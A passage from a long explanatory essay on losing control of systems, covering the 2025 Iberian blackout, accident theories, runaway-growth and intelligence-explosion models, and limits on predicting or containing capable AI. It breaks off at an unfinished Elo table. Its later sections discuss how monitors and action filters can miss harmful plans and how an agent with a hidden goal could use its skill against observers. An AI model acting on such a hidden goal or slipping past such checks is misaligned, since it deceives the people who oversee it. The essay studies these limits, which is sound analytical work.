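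In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency on the grid twice began to swing back and forth, at 12:03 and 12:19. Spanish and French operators switched on extra lines and reduced exports, which damped the swings but also raised the voltage. The swings were the most obvious warning sign, and they had stopped by 12:22, more than ten minutes before the first major disconnection. At 12:32 the voltage was still within its limits.

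| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces begin to disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of the European grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
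| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops carrying power and the system collapses |

Spanish rules allowed the main 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, but required some generators to stay connected only up to that same voltage. This left almost no margin, and many generators' protective settings did not match the requirements. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) reports that the main network near Granada was at only 417.9 kV when a transformer disconnected.

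Operators had connected about 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity by 12:32. They had to connect the rest by hand and did not have enough time. Automatic defences disconnected customers as planned, but engineers had designed these defences for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, a larger reserve of equipment for managing reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

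The overvoltage that helped to bring down the grid also did not count as a voltage violation on the official scale for grid incidents. A violation has to last more than 30 seconds, and Spain's voltage stayed more than 10% above its reference value for 16 seconds, according to an extract from the panel's full report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026).

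Most power stations need electricity from the grid to start. Operators therefore restored the system using power from neighbouring countries and from "black-start" plants, which can start without outside power. ENTSO-E (2025) describes the main steps. Operators restored a line between France and Spain at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse, and the link to Morocco at 13:04, while Spanish hydroelectric plants began black starts. Portugal's two black-start plants succeeded at 16:11 and 17:26 after earlier attempts had failed, and a line from Spain sped up the restoration there from 18:36. Several local restarts in Spain failed, and operators had to power those regions from neighbouring ones.

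Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 4:00. The national grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reported that 99.95% of Spanish demand was back by 7:00. Restoring Spain's transmission network took about 2,000 times as long as the 27 seconds from the Granada disconnection to the collapse.

### Replies to Perrow

Perrow's warning about safety devices fits both cases. Trading firms' pauses removed buyers when the market most needed them, and overvoltage protection spread the failure from one Spanish generator to the next. Perrow's critics accept that such accidents happen but deny that they are inevitable.

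In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes one example, the US Navy's aircraft carriers. Carrier crews handle the conflict between central control and independent action by switching between them. Rank governs routine work, but during flight operations even a junior sailor who sees a danger can stop a landing. Crews also train constantly, check one another's work and reward people for reporting their own mistakes.

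The researchers chose these organisations because they were successful, so their studies cannot show whether others followed the same practices and still had accidents. Some of the systems are also less tightly coupled than they appear. The Berkeley researchers also studied air traffic controllers, who keep aircraft miles apart and can make arriving flights circle until there is room to land. Their record may show that loosening a system makes it safer, a conclusion Perrow would readily accept.

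The political scientist Scott Sagan compared normal accident theory with high reliability theory in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found a series of near-disasters, even though the military had the money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid mistakes that should have made it highly reliable. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the alarm for sabotage. The alert also reached Volk Field in Wisconsin, where faulty wiring set off the alarm for war instead. Pilots there were about to take off in nuclear-armed fighters when an officer drove onto the runway to stop them.

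Sagan also found safeguards that created new dangers. In January 1968, a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland. The bomber was watching the station so that, if commanders lost contact with the station, they could find out whether the cause was an attack or a technical fault. If the bomber had crashed into the station, they would have lost contact with both at once, as they would in an attack. Sagan concluded that his evidence favoured Perrow, and that organisations often hid their near-disasters or explained them away instead of learning from them. But since none of these near-disasters led to nuclear war, a defender of high reliability can count each one as an error that the system caught.

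Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that accidents are failures of control. They happen when designers or managers fail to enforce a limit that would have kept the system safe, and every part may still work as specified. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a landing and shut off the engines too early, which backup engines would not have prevented. Leveson considers complexity and coupling results of design, which engineers can change. At Three Mile Island, a lamp that showed the relief valve's actual position might have prevented the accident.

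Earlier incidents support Leveson's view that people can foresee these accidents. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer as Three Mile Island's. Operators cut back the emergency water, as operators later did at Three Mile Island, but they discovered the leak after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer urged new instructions for operators, but these did not reach Three Mile Island in time. The causes of the Iberian blackout closely resembled those of a 2024 grid failure in south-eastern Europe, according to Power Magazine. ENTSO-E considers the solutions already technically feasible. A defender of Perrow could answer, as Sagan would, that organisations often fail to act on such warnings, so accidents that engineers could prevent will keep happening.

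Perrow's claim is impossible to refute if it means only that an accident will happen eventually, because a system that has had no accident may just not have run for long enough. Comparing accident rates would be a better test. If Perrow is right, complex and tightly coupled systems should have more accidents of this kind than simpler systems with similar hazards, even under excellent management. If the Berkeley researchers are right, rates should differ widely between organisations that run the same technology, such as companies with nearly identical reactors. Leveson's theory implies that redesign should prevent more accidents than it creates. Researchers would have to rate each system's complexity and coupling, and list the limits it must enforce, before any accident happens, to avoid hindsight bias.

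Severe accidents are too rare to settle the question quickly. Showing with 95% confidence that a type of reactor has less than one severe accident per 10,000 years of operation would require about 30,000 reactor-years without one, which the world's roughly 400 power reactors would take 75 years to accumulate. Near-disasters are much more common, and they would be more informative if organisations recorded how many safeguards were left when each one ended. If most ended with several left, that would support the Berkeley researchers, but if many ended as the alarm at Volk Field did, with one officer reaching the runway in time, that would support Perrow and Sagan.

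## Growth that outruns the response to it

In a cascade, failures multiply faster than a controller can respond. A system can also grow faster than its controller can respond while everything in it works as intended. Under some equations, a growing quantity becomes infinite on a definite date, and people have used such equations to forecast both the end of humanity and an explosion of machine intelligence. For control, the time each doubling takes matters much more than the infinity.

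### How growth becomes infinite in a finite time

A quantity x grows exponentially if it always grows at the same percentage rate. In symbols, dx/dt = kx, where k is the growth rate. At 3% a year, x doubles every 23 years however large it gets, but it never becomes infinite at any date.

Now suppose that the growth rate itself rises with size:

dx/dt = k x^(1+ε)

The growth rate is now kx^ε, so if ε is above zero, a larger quantity grows by a larger percentage. Dividing both sides by x^(1+ε) and integrating from the starting value x₀ gives

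1/x^ε = 1/x₀^ε − kεt

The right-hand side falls steadily and reaches zero at

t* = 1/(k ε x₀^ε)

The left-hand side is zero only if x is infinite, so x has a finite-time singularity at t*. With k = 0.03, ε = 1 and x₀ = 1, growth starts at 3% a year and t* is 33⅓ years.

| Years | x at a constant growth rate | x when the rate rises with size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.35 | 1.43 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 2.5 |
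| 30 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 33 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 33⅓ | 2.72 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes 16 years and 8 months, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 33⅓ years. A smaller ε only postpones the singularity, to 333 years at ε = 0.1. It is hard to tell from early measurements which equation applies, because the two columns differ by only 6% after ten years.

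Vinge denied that anything would become infinite in the technological singularity. The equation doesn't prove him wrong, because it must stop describing the world some time before t*. Sandberg argues that it can still be a good model until then, and quotes the view that such singularities "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime".

### The doomsday forecast of 1960

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois applied this kind of equation to the human population. In most species, crowding slows growth. The three researchers supposed that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can improve its living conditions and grow faster. They fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958:

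N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The formula solves the growth equation above with ε equal to 1/0.99, or about 1.01. It matched the estimates to within about 7% on average, and N becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. The researchers put the uncertainty in that date at five and a half years. They joked that people would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and Time (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really expect an infinite population.

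The date has now passed. The formula gives 205 billion people for the start of 2026, while the actual population is about 8.3 billion, according to HeadTopics' *Doomsday-Prognose 2026*. The United Nations projected in 2024 that the population will peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

Accounts differ on when the forecast failed. UA.News' *Von Foerster's 2026 humanity collapse prediction did not come true* (2026) cites the historian Alan MacEachern, who says the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s, and that the population began to fall behind it around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, says the population was still ahead of the formula in 1994, while the blog post *End of the world in 2026?* dates the failure to about 2000. But the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says the population's growth rate peaked in the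 early 1960s, only a few years after the forecast.

These dates are compatible because a growth rate can change long before its effect on the total becomes obvious. The formula requires growth of 1.5% a year in 1960, 2.1% in 1980 and 3% in 1994. In the 1960s the population grew by about 2% a year, so it moved ahead of the formula's total and stayed ahead until the 1990s. The forecast therefore looked accurate for about thirty years after the acceleration behind it had stopped. The growth rate was a better test of whether the model still worked than the number of people.

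*End of the world in 2026?* attributes the forecast's failure to the model's lack of any limit on resources. Falling birth rates explain it more directly, and they fell while the world's food supply was growing. IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the global birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot had suggested a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism that would hold the population constant by reducing families to just over two children. Nobody built one for the whole world, but families' decisions and individual countries' policies lowered birth rates and gradually removed the feedback that the forecast depended on.

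### What a resistive term changes

In the 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, the physicist and science-fiction writer Gregory Benford objected to forecasts of infinite growth. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", meaning that nothing works perfectly, so breakdowns and supply failures will interrupt any runaway process.

In the example that diverges after 33⅓ years, a resistive term might look like this:

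dx/dt = 0.03x²(1 − x/100)

While x is small, the factor in brackets is almost 1, so it has little effect. As x approaches 100, the factor approaches zero, so growth stops and x never becomes infinite. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* adds a similar limiting term to the 1960 population equation and fits the actual population reasonably well.

Benford is right about the infinity, but removing it may not help a controller much. With the resistive term, x reaches 10 after 30.8 years instead of 30, and reaches 90 only 4.4 years later. A controller who starts responding when x reaches 10, and needs five years to do so, will act after nearly all the growth has happened. A much lower ceiling or earlier resistance would help, but a controller can know that a limit exists without knowing where it is.

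### Good's argument and Hanson's objection

I. J. Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion resembles the population model, with machines in place of people. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design one better still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

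The conclusion doesn't follow from continued improvement alone. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If each later gain is half the previous one (5 points, then 2.5, and so on), every machine is better than the last, but none ever scores more than 120.

Robin Hanson argued in the 1998 debate that improvements get harder because people make the easiest ones first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers also improve more slowly as they gain experience. Computers had been making engineers more capable for decades, but chips had also become harder to design. As a result, Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips, had not accelerated.

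Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite evidence that supports Hanson. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research. But AI might supply the additional research itself. A better chip doesn't increase the number of chip designers, but more efficient AI software lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers.

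*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes a model that includes both effects. If A is the efficiency of AI software, and AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers, then

dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 + λ − β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. It is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. The model is the growth equation from the start of the section with ε = λ − β, so it diverges if λ is larger than β. Hanson's objection is, in effect, that β is at least as large as λ. The blog post *Lossy self-improvement* makes a similar objection to recent claims about AI. It predicts that adding agents and computers to a problem will increase repetition and waste, and that progress will look closer to linear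 than exponential.

The continuous equation also assumes that every improvement immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But each round of improvement takes time, which *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the generation time. It may be seconds for software that controls how a model works, months for training a new model and decades for a new method of making chips. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only finitely many improvements can happen by any given date, and a singularity is impossible.

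This makes the quantity much less likely to become infinite, but it doesn't make the growth manageable. Suppose the quantity in the earlier example compounds once a year, so each year's value is x + 0.03x², where x is the previous year's value. It reaches about 12 after 33 years, when the continuous version has nearly diverged, then passes 100 in year 37 and a million in year 40.

### Does AI research already sustain its own acceleration?

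Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into a single score.

In their calculation, making AI algorithms 2.7 times as efficient, so that they need that much less computing power for the same result, raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. Past data suggest that efficiency grows about as fast as research effort, since both have roughly tripled each year. For the loop to keep accelerating, the extra 6.5 points must therefore multiply research effort by more than 2.7, which takes a gain of about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make research about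 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey of engineers at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The engineers said the model made them four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

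However, the average could hide a recent increase. If AI had helped little over the first eight points and the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight, each of those eight would have brought a 19% gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has probably been rising.

The 15% threshold is uncertain too. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but one estimate they list is tenfold. If efficiency grew tenfold while research effort only tripled, the threshold would be about 7%, below the estimated 9%. The threshold could also be higher than 15%. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, each unit of effort is producing less progress, which raises the threshold.

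Two of the paper's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, call the estimate "very loose" and say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Nobody seems to have shown that the loop is self-sustaining, but the margin is too small to be reassuring.

Some of the most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's reports about itself. Besides the fourfold gain in the survey, the company reports that the code each engineer added per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. When it compared Claude with human researchers at choosing what to do in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview made the better decision 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. Anthropic produced these figures itself and sells the product they describe. Engineers can also write eight times as much code without making eight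 times as many discoveries, and choosing well between options is only part of leading a research project.

Even a real acceleration might not last. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process needed almost no computing power, training would still need at least half as much as before, so the overall gain could never exceed a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration of this kind a "growth spurt". A shortage of data, a shortage of computers for experiments, or political resistance could end one. At least 20 American data-centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition.

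*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the feedback with a reproduction number, which works like the average number of further failures in a cascade and has the same threshold of 1. A system can pass this threshold before any acceleration is visible, and progress can be fast below it, for instance because companies are buying more computers. The pace of progress alone is therefore weak evidence for or against an intelligence explosion.

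### Doubling time and response time

A controller can be overwhelmed without any of this feedback, because ordinary exponential growth is enough. If a quantity doubles every D months and the controller takes R months to respond, the quantity grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(R/D)

Suppose a government notices a problem and needs three years to write a rule and bring it into force. The table shows how much various quantities grow in that time, and how small each must be when the work starts for the rule to take effect before the quantity reaches a dangerous level.

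| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in three years | Latest point at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 years | 1.03-fold | 1.09-fold | 91% of the dangerous level |
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 35-fold | 2.8% |
| 4 months | 8-fold | 512-fold | 0.2% |

The two faster rates are realistic for AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. METR measures an AI system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes half the time, judged by how long they take skilled people. In 2025 METR found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Anthropic's 2026 report *When AI builds itself* puts the more recent doubling time at roughly four months. If time horizons kept doubling every four months, AI systems would go from one-hour tasks when the government began its work to 512-hour tasks, about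 three months of full-time work, when the rule took effect three years later.

Task length is only one measure of capability, and a 512-fold increase doesn't make a system 512 times as intelligent or as dangerous. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that METR's measure could even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. A system would only have to perform the kinds of tasks in the test with perfect reliability, and it might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. The choice of scale also affects how fast progress seems. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo points, the standard rating, but the same improvement is exponential when measured as the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A regulator therefore needs a measure tied to the harm in question, such as how often a system can break into a protected network, and that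 measure may have a very different doubling time.

Steady exponential growth is easy to predict, but people can still lose control of it. A government that knew the doubling time could act early enough, but it would have to persuade people to restrict something when it was at 0.2% of the level that worries them. It would also need an accurate estimate of the doubling time. If it planned for seven months and the true figure was four, the quantity after three years would be more than 14 times what it expected.

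AI progress can also become unmanageable without a singularity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of AI making research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the growth curve. Each year would then bring as much progress as a decade did before, and companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new capability.

Control is possible again if the response speeds up or the growth slows down. Cutting the rule-making from three years to one would reduce the growth in the meantime from 512-fold to eightfold. Limits on how much capability may increase each month would lengthen the doubling time, and pauses like those AI companies announced in 2026 stop the growth for a while. A government can also do the slow work in advance by passing a law whose requirements take effect automatically when a system reaches a measured level of capability.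 Such a law doesn't require forecasting when that will happen, but it does require measuring the right capability and testing systems often enough that the capability doesn't double several times between tests.

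## Predicting programs and agents more capable than the observer

A law that takes effect when a test reveals a dangerous capability is useful only if testers can find out what a system will do. Two theoretical limits make this harder. No procedure can predict the behaviour of every computer program, and observers usually can't predict the exact moves of an agent more skilled at its task than they are. Neither limit is enough to establish that advanced AI is uncontrollable, though people have drawn that conclusion from each.

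### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish and others run forever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell which is which in every case.

Suppose somebody claims to have written a checker that takes any program and any input, and always answers correctly whether the program will stop. A program is a piece of text, so it can be the input to another program, or even to itself. A sceptic could use the checker to write a program called Contrary, which takes the text of a program P and follows two steps:

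1. Use the checker to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
2. If the answer is yes, run forever. If the answer is no, stop.

The sceptic then runs Contrary on its own text. If the checker predicts that Contrary will stop, Contrary runs forever, and if it predicts that Contrary will run forever, Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no checker can be right about every program. The question of whether a program will stop is therefore undecidable, meaning that no single procedure answers it correctly in every case.

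In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that, for any behaviour that some programs have and others don't, no procedure can always tell whether a given program has it. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of checking that a program accepts only one password. Rice's theorem applies to a program's behaviour and not to its text, so a checker can still count a program's lines or search them for a forbidden command.

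### Why no test for harm works on every program

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety. Suppose a test could determine, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. To find out whether some program T stops, a programmer could write a new program that first runs T in isolation, where it can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm only if T stops. The test for harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

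"Superintelligence Cannot be Contained" assumes that a superintelligence could run any program on input as complicated as the state of the world, and concludes that no procedure can solve the problem of containing it. Containment here means a strategy that stops the machine when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act the rest of the time. Without the second requirement, an operator could prevent all the harm the machine might do by never switching it on, and wouldn't have to predict anything. The theorem rules out a filter that stops every harmful action and allows every harmless one, but it doesn't rule out a filter that stops every harmful action and some harmless ones too.

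The proof also assumes unlimited memory and time. A computer with one kilobyte of memory has only 2⁸¹⁹² possible memory states. If it receives no new input and is still running after that many steps, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat itself forever. Running the program for that many steps would therefore show whether it ever halts, but 2⁸¹⁹² is a number with 2,467 digits, so the check would take far too long to carry out.

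Questions about a program's behavior are much easier to answer when they cover a limited number of steps. To learn whether a program will do something harmful in its first million steps, a tester can run it for a million steps on an isolated computer. But the tester has to know what input the program will receive, which is hard if the input will come from the outside world.

### When there is no shortcut

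Sometimes running a program is the only way to find out what it does. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can predict its result with less work than the process itself takes.

Many processes can be predicted without working through every step. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of a coin that starts out showing heads and turns over every minute. It will show heads after a hundred minutes because a hundred is even.

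One of Wolfram's best-known examples, a row of cells that starts with one black cell and the rest white, seems to have no such shortcut. At each step, every cell follows the same rule. A cell with a white left neighbour becomes black if it or its right neighbour is black. A cell with a black left neighbour becomes black only if it and its right neighbour are both white. Nobody knows how to find the colour of the middle cell after a million steps without doing more or less all the computation, but nobody has proved that a shortcut is impossible.

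Irreducibility differs from chaos, in which forecasts fail because of small errors in the starting state. A forecaster of these cells knows the starting state and the rule exactly and lacks only computing time. With a computer ten times as fast as the original, the forecaster could run a copy and see the original's future in advance. Without a faster computer, the forecaster can run the copy first and start the original later, as companies do when they test software before releasing it. The forecast is reliable only if the original receives the same input as the copy.

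*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible systems become predictable when the forecaster ignores small-scale details. Similarly, long-run averages can remain predictable in chaotic systems.

### All programs and particular programs

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, cites Rice's theorem and irreducibility as related to his own result that people cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are. He concludes that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". He still thinks people can make AI safer, because they can make some predictions about the systems they design. His conclusion is easy to accept if 100% safe means that no accident is possible, since bridges and lifts aren't safe in that sense either. Rice's theorem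 doesn't show how far short of 100% a carefully designed system must fall.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied to Alfonseca and colleagues in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), pointing out that engineers are interested in particular programs, not arbitrary ones. People can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that an operating system works as specified. CSER also argues that designers could build an AI that surpasses people at everything they routinely do without running arbitrary programs, but accepts that such an AI could still be too complicated to predict in practice.

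Research on the "busy beaver" problem shows how much people can learn about particular programs. The problem concerns Turing machines, simple imaginary computers that read and write symbols on a tape. S(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any machine with n internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops. Anyone who could calculate S(n) for every n could solve the halting problem, because an n-state machine still running after S(n) steps will never stop. Since the halting problem is unsolvable, no procedure can calculate S(n) for every n.

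Alfonseca and colleagues used this problem to show how hard it is to predict even tiny programs. When they wrote, nobody knew S(5), and about 40 five-state machines had resisted analysis. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) has since proved that S(5) is 47,176,870. The proof covers 181,385,789 machines, using procedures that each settle a large family of machines and individual proofs for the remaining 13. One of these 13 runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it enters a loop. In 1990 Allen Brady, who had found S(4), predicted that nobody would ever prove this value of S(5).

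The six-state case may be much harder. Blanchard and colleagues report that whether some six-state machines halt seems to depend on difficult unsolved problems in mathematics. A standard set of axioms for mathematics is too weak to prove the value of S(748). But finding S(n) requires analysing every n-state machine, including the most awkward, whereas engineers can choose to write a program that is easy to analyse.

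A safety checker can also reject any program it can't prove safe. Every program it approves is then safe, provided that its definition of safety is right, but it rejects some safe programs too. The Linux operating system uses such a checker for small programs that users load into its core. The checker rejects a program unless it can establish that the program will finish and use only the memory it is allowed to use.

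At present, a checker that required a proof of harmlessness would reject every large AI model. To write the proof, somebody would have to define harm precisely, describe the world in which the AI acts, and prove something about billions of numbers set by training rather than by an engineer. These difficulties come from the size of the models and the vagueness of harm, so they would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

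A controller can also check each action just before it happens. Nobody can always tell in advance whether the program that Alfonseca and colleagues constructed will reach its harmful step, but a controller can block that step without predicting it. The controller must still recognise a harmful action in time, which is difficult when the harm comes from a combination of steps that each look harmless.

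### Can a forecaster know its own limits?

Undecidability might also limit what forecasters can know about their own accuracy. In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) considers an agent that forecasts chaotic systems and tries to verify its own prediction horizon. The agent would have to show that, from every possible starting state, its error stays within a chosen tolerance up to the horizon. Ganguly argues that no agent can do this for all chaotic systems, because it would amount to solving the halting problem.

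The paper only sketches a proof and doesn't show in detail how to turn a halting question into a question about horizons. Like the theorems it draws on, the conclusion concerns all systems at once. For a particular system, a forecaster can estimate the horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened, as weather services do. The estimate isn't guaranteed to hold, and it can fail without warning if the system's rules change, so a controller that relies on forecasts should keep measuring their errors.

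### Vinge's principle

When Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence, the magazine editor John Campbell rejected it and told him that no one could write it. An author can't work out what a much more intelligent character would do. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI safety, generalises this to any domain too complicated for perfect play, where less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

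Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997. Anyone who always knew where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so they couldn't have predicted all its moves unaided. They could still predict some of them, since even a beginner can often guess that a strong player whose queen is taken will capture the piece that took it.

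A reader of the Arbital page objected that people could predict Deep Blue's moves by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle they could, but Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second. Someone who took a minute over each would need about 380 years, working day and night, to reproduce one second of its calculations. Whether Vinge's principle applies therefore depends on the observer's time and tools. With a second copy of Deep Blue, a person who knew nothing about chess could predict most of its moves.

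Yampolskiy uses the same reasoning to prove that a superintelligence is unpredictable. Anyone who could accurately predict its decisions could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats the proof and calls unpredictability one of many impossibility results in AI safety.

The proof shows at most that an unaided person can't predict every decision. Safety usually requires a much weaker prediction, that no decision will fall into some forbidden set. A beginner who plays chess against a program online can't predict its next move but knows that the move will be legal, because the website accepts only legal moves. Limits that an agent can't break make its behaviour partly predictable, however capable it is.

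### Why the outcome can be surer than the moves

A beginner can also be almost certain of losing to Deep Blue. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* describes how observers can be unsure which actions a more capable agent will take but confident of the result. This may seem paradoxical, because the actions determine the result.

Arbital compares the chess program Deep Blue with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, a spectator assigns a probability to every legal move. Deep Blue plays the move it calculates to be best, while RandomBlue, in the same position, picks a move at random using the spectator's probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator expects Deep Blue to beat a strong opponent and RandomBlue to lose.

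Suppose the spectator can't recognise every blunder and gives blunders a total probability of 10% on each turn. RandomBlue would then play 40 moves without a blunder only about 1.5% of the time. Deep Blue would avoid nearly all blunders, because it searches for moves that lead to a win. The spectator knows this but can't use it to improve the probabilities, because that would require knowing which moves are blunders.

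A surprising move also has opposite implications for the two programs. If Deep Blue makes a move the spectator thought very unlikely, it has probably found something the spectator missed, and its chances of winning look better. The same move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

Yudkowsky had used a randomised Kasparov for the same purpose in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008). One commenter replied that an opponent who moves at random is also unpredictable move by move, yet almost certain to lose. Another, commenting on *Belief in Intelligence*, made the same point about a pinball, which bounces unpredictably but always ends up in the hole at the bottom. A third answered that the probabilities of the bounces are enough to calculate where the ball will end up. A spectator's probabilities for Kasparov's individual moves aren't enough to predict that he will win, because the spectator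 also has to know that he is trying to win.

Another commenter made a closer comparison, to a thermostat. A capable agent also controls its surroundings, so an observer who knows its target can often predict the result without predicting the actions, just as the owner of a heated room can predict its temperature without predicting when the heater will run.

### What a forecast of the outcome requires

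In *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city Yudkowsky doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident they will reach the airport. His confidence depends on believing that the friend wants him to catch his flight, is good at planning a route, and knows the city.

A more capable agent is more likely to reach its goal, so an observer who is wrong about the goal will be confidently wrong about the result. For example, a skilled driver who secretly wants a passenger to miss a flight will use that skill to cause the delay, and the passenger can't tell whether an unfamiliar turn is a shortcut or a detour. Bostrom's forecast that a superintelligence would reshape the world to suit its creators' values has this weakness.

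Observers can sometimes infer an agent's goal from its past actions, since an outcome that they all led to may be what it is aiming for. Arbital adds that people might understand an agent's methods without knowing its goal. Someone who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Understanding an agent's methods helps observers predict what resources it will seek, but not what it will do with them.

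The forecast also requires a closed domain, in which the observer knows all the kinds of action available. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) gives the example of a novice who can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. His other example is tic-tac-toe, where a person who knows the basic strategy can't lose, even to a perfect player. But that strategy would be little help against a machine that could use its circuits as a radio, connect to the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent.

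In an open domain, people may not recognise a successful plan when they see it. Yudkowsky imagines showing a drawing of an air conditioner to people in the 11th century who wanted to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run river water over the walls, but they would lack the physics to see why the air conditioner would work. Similarly, a guard who checks every action before it happens may not recognise a harmful one that relies on facts the guard doesn't know.

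An agent that is less capable than people overall can still surprise them, because it may search among possibilities they never consider. Blocking actions an agent doesn't need, such as accessing the internet, makes it easier to predict, whether it is more or less capable than people.

### Putting a number on the gap

If one chess player's Elo rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

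E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Every extra 400 points multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. The last column of the table assumes that there are no draws and that the games are independent.

| Rating lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning 100 games in a row |
|---|---|---|
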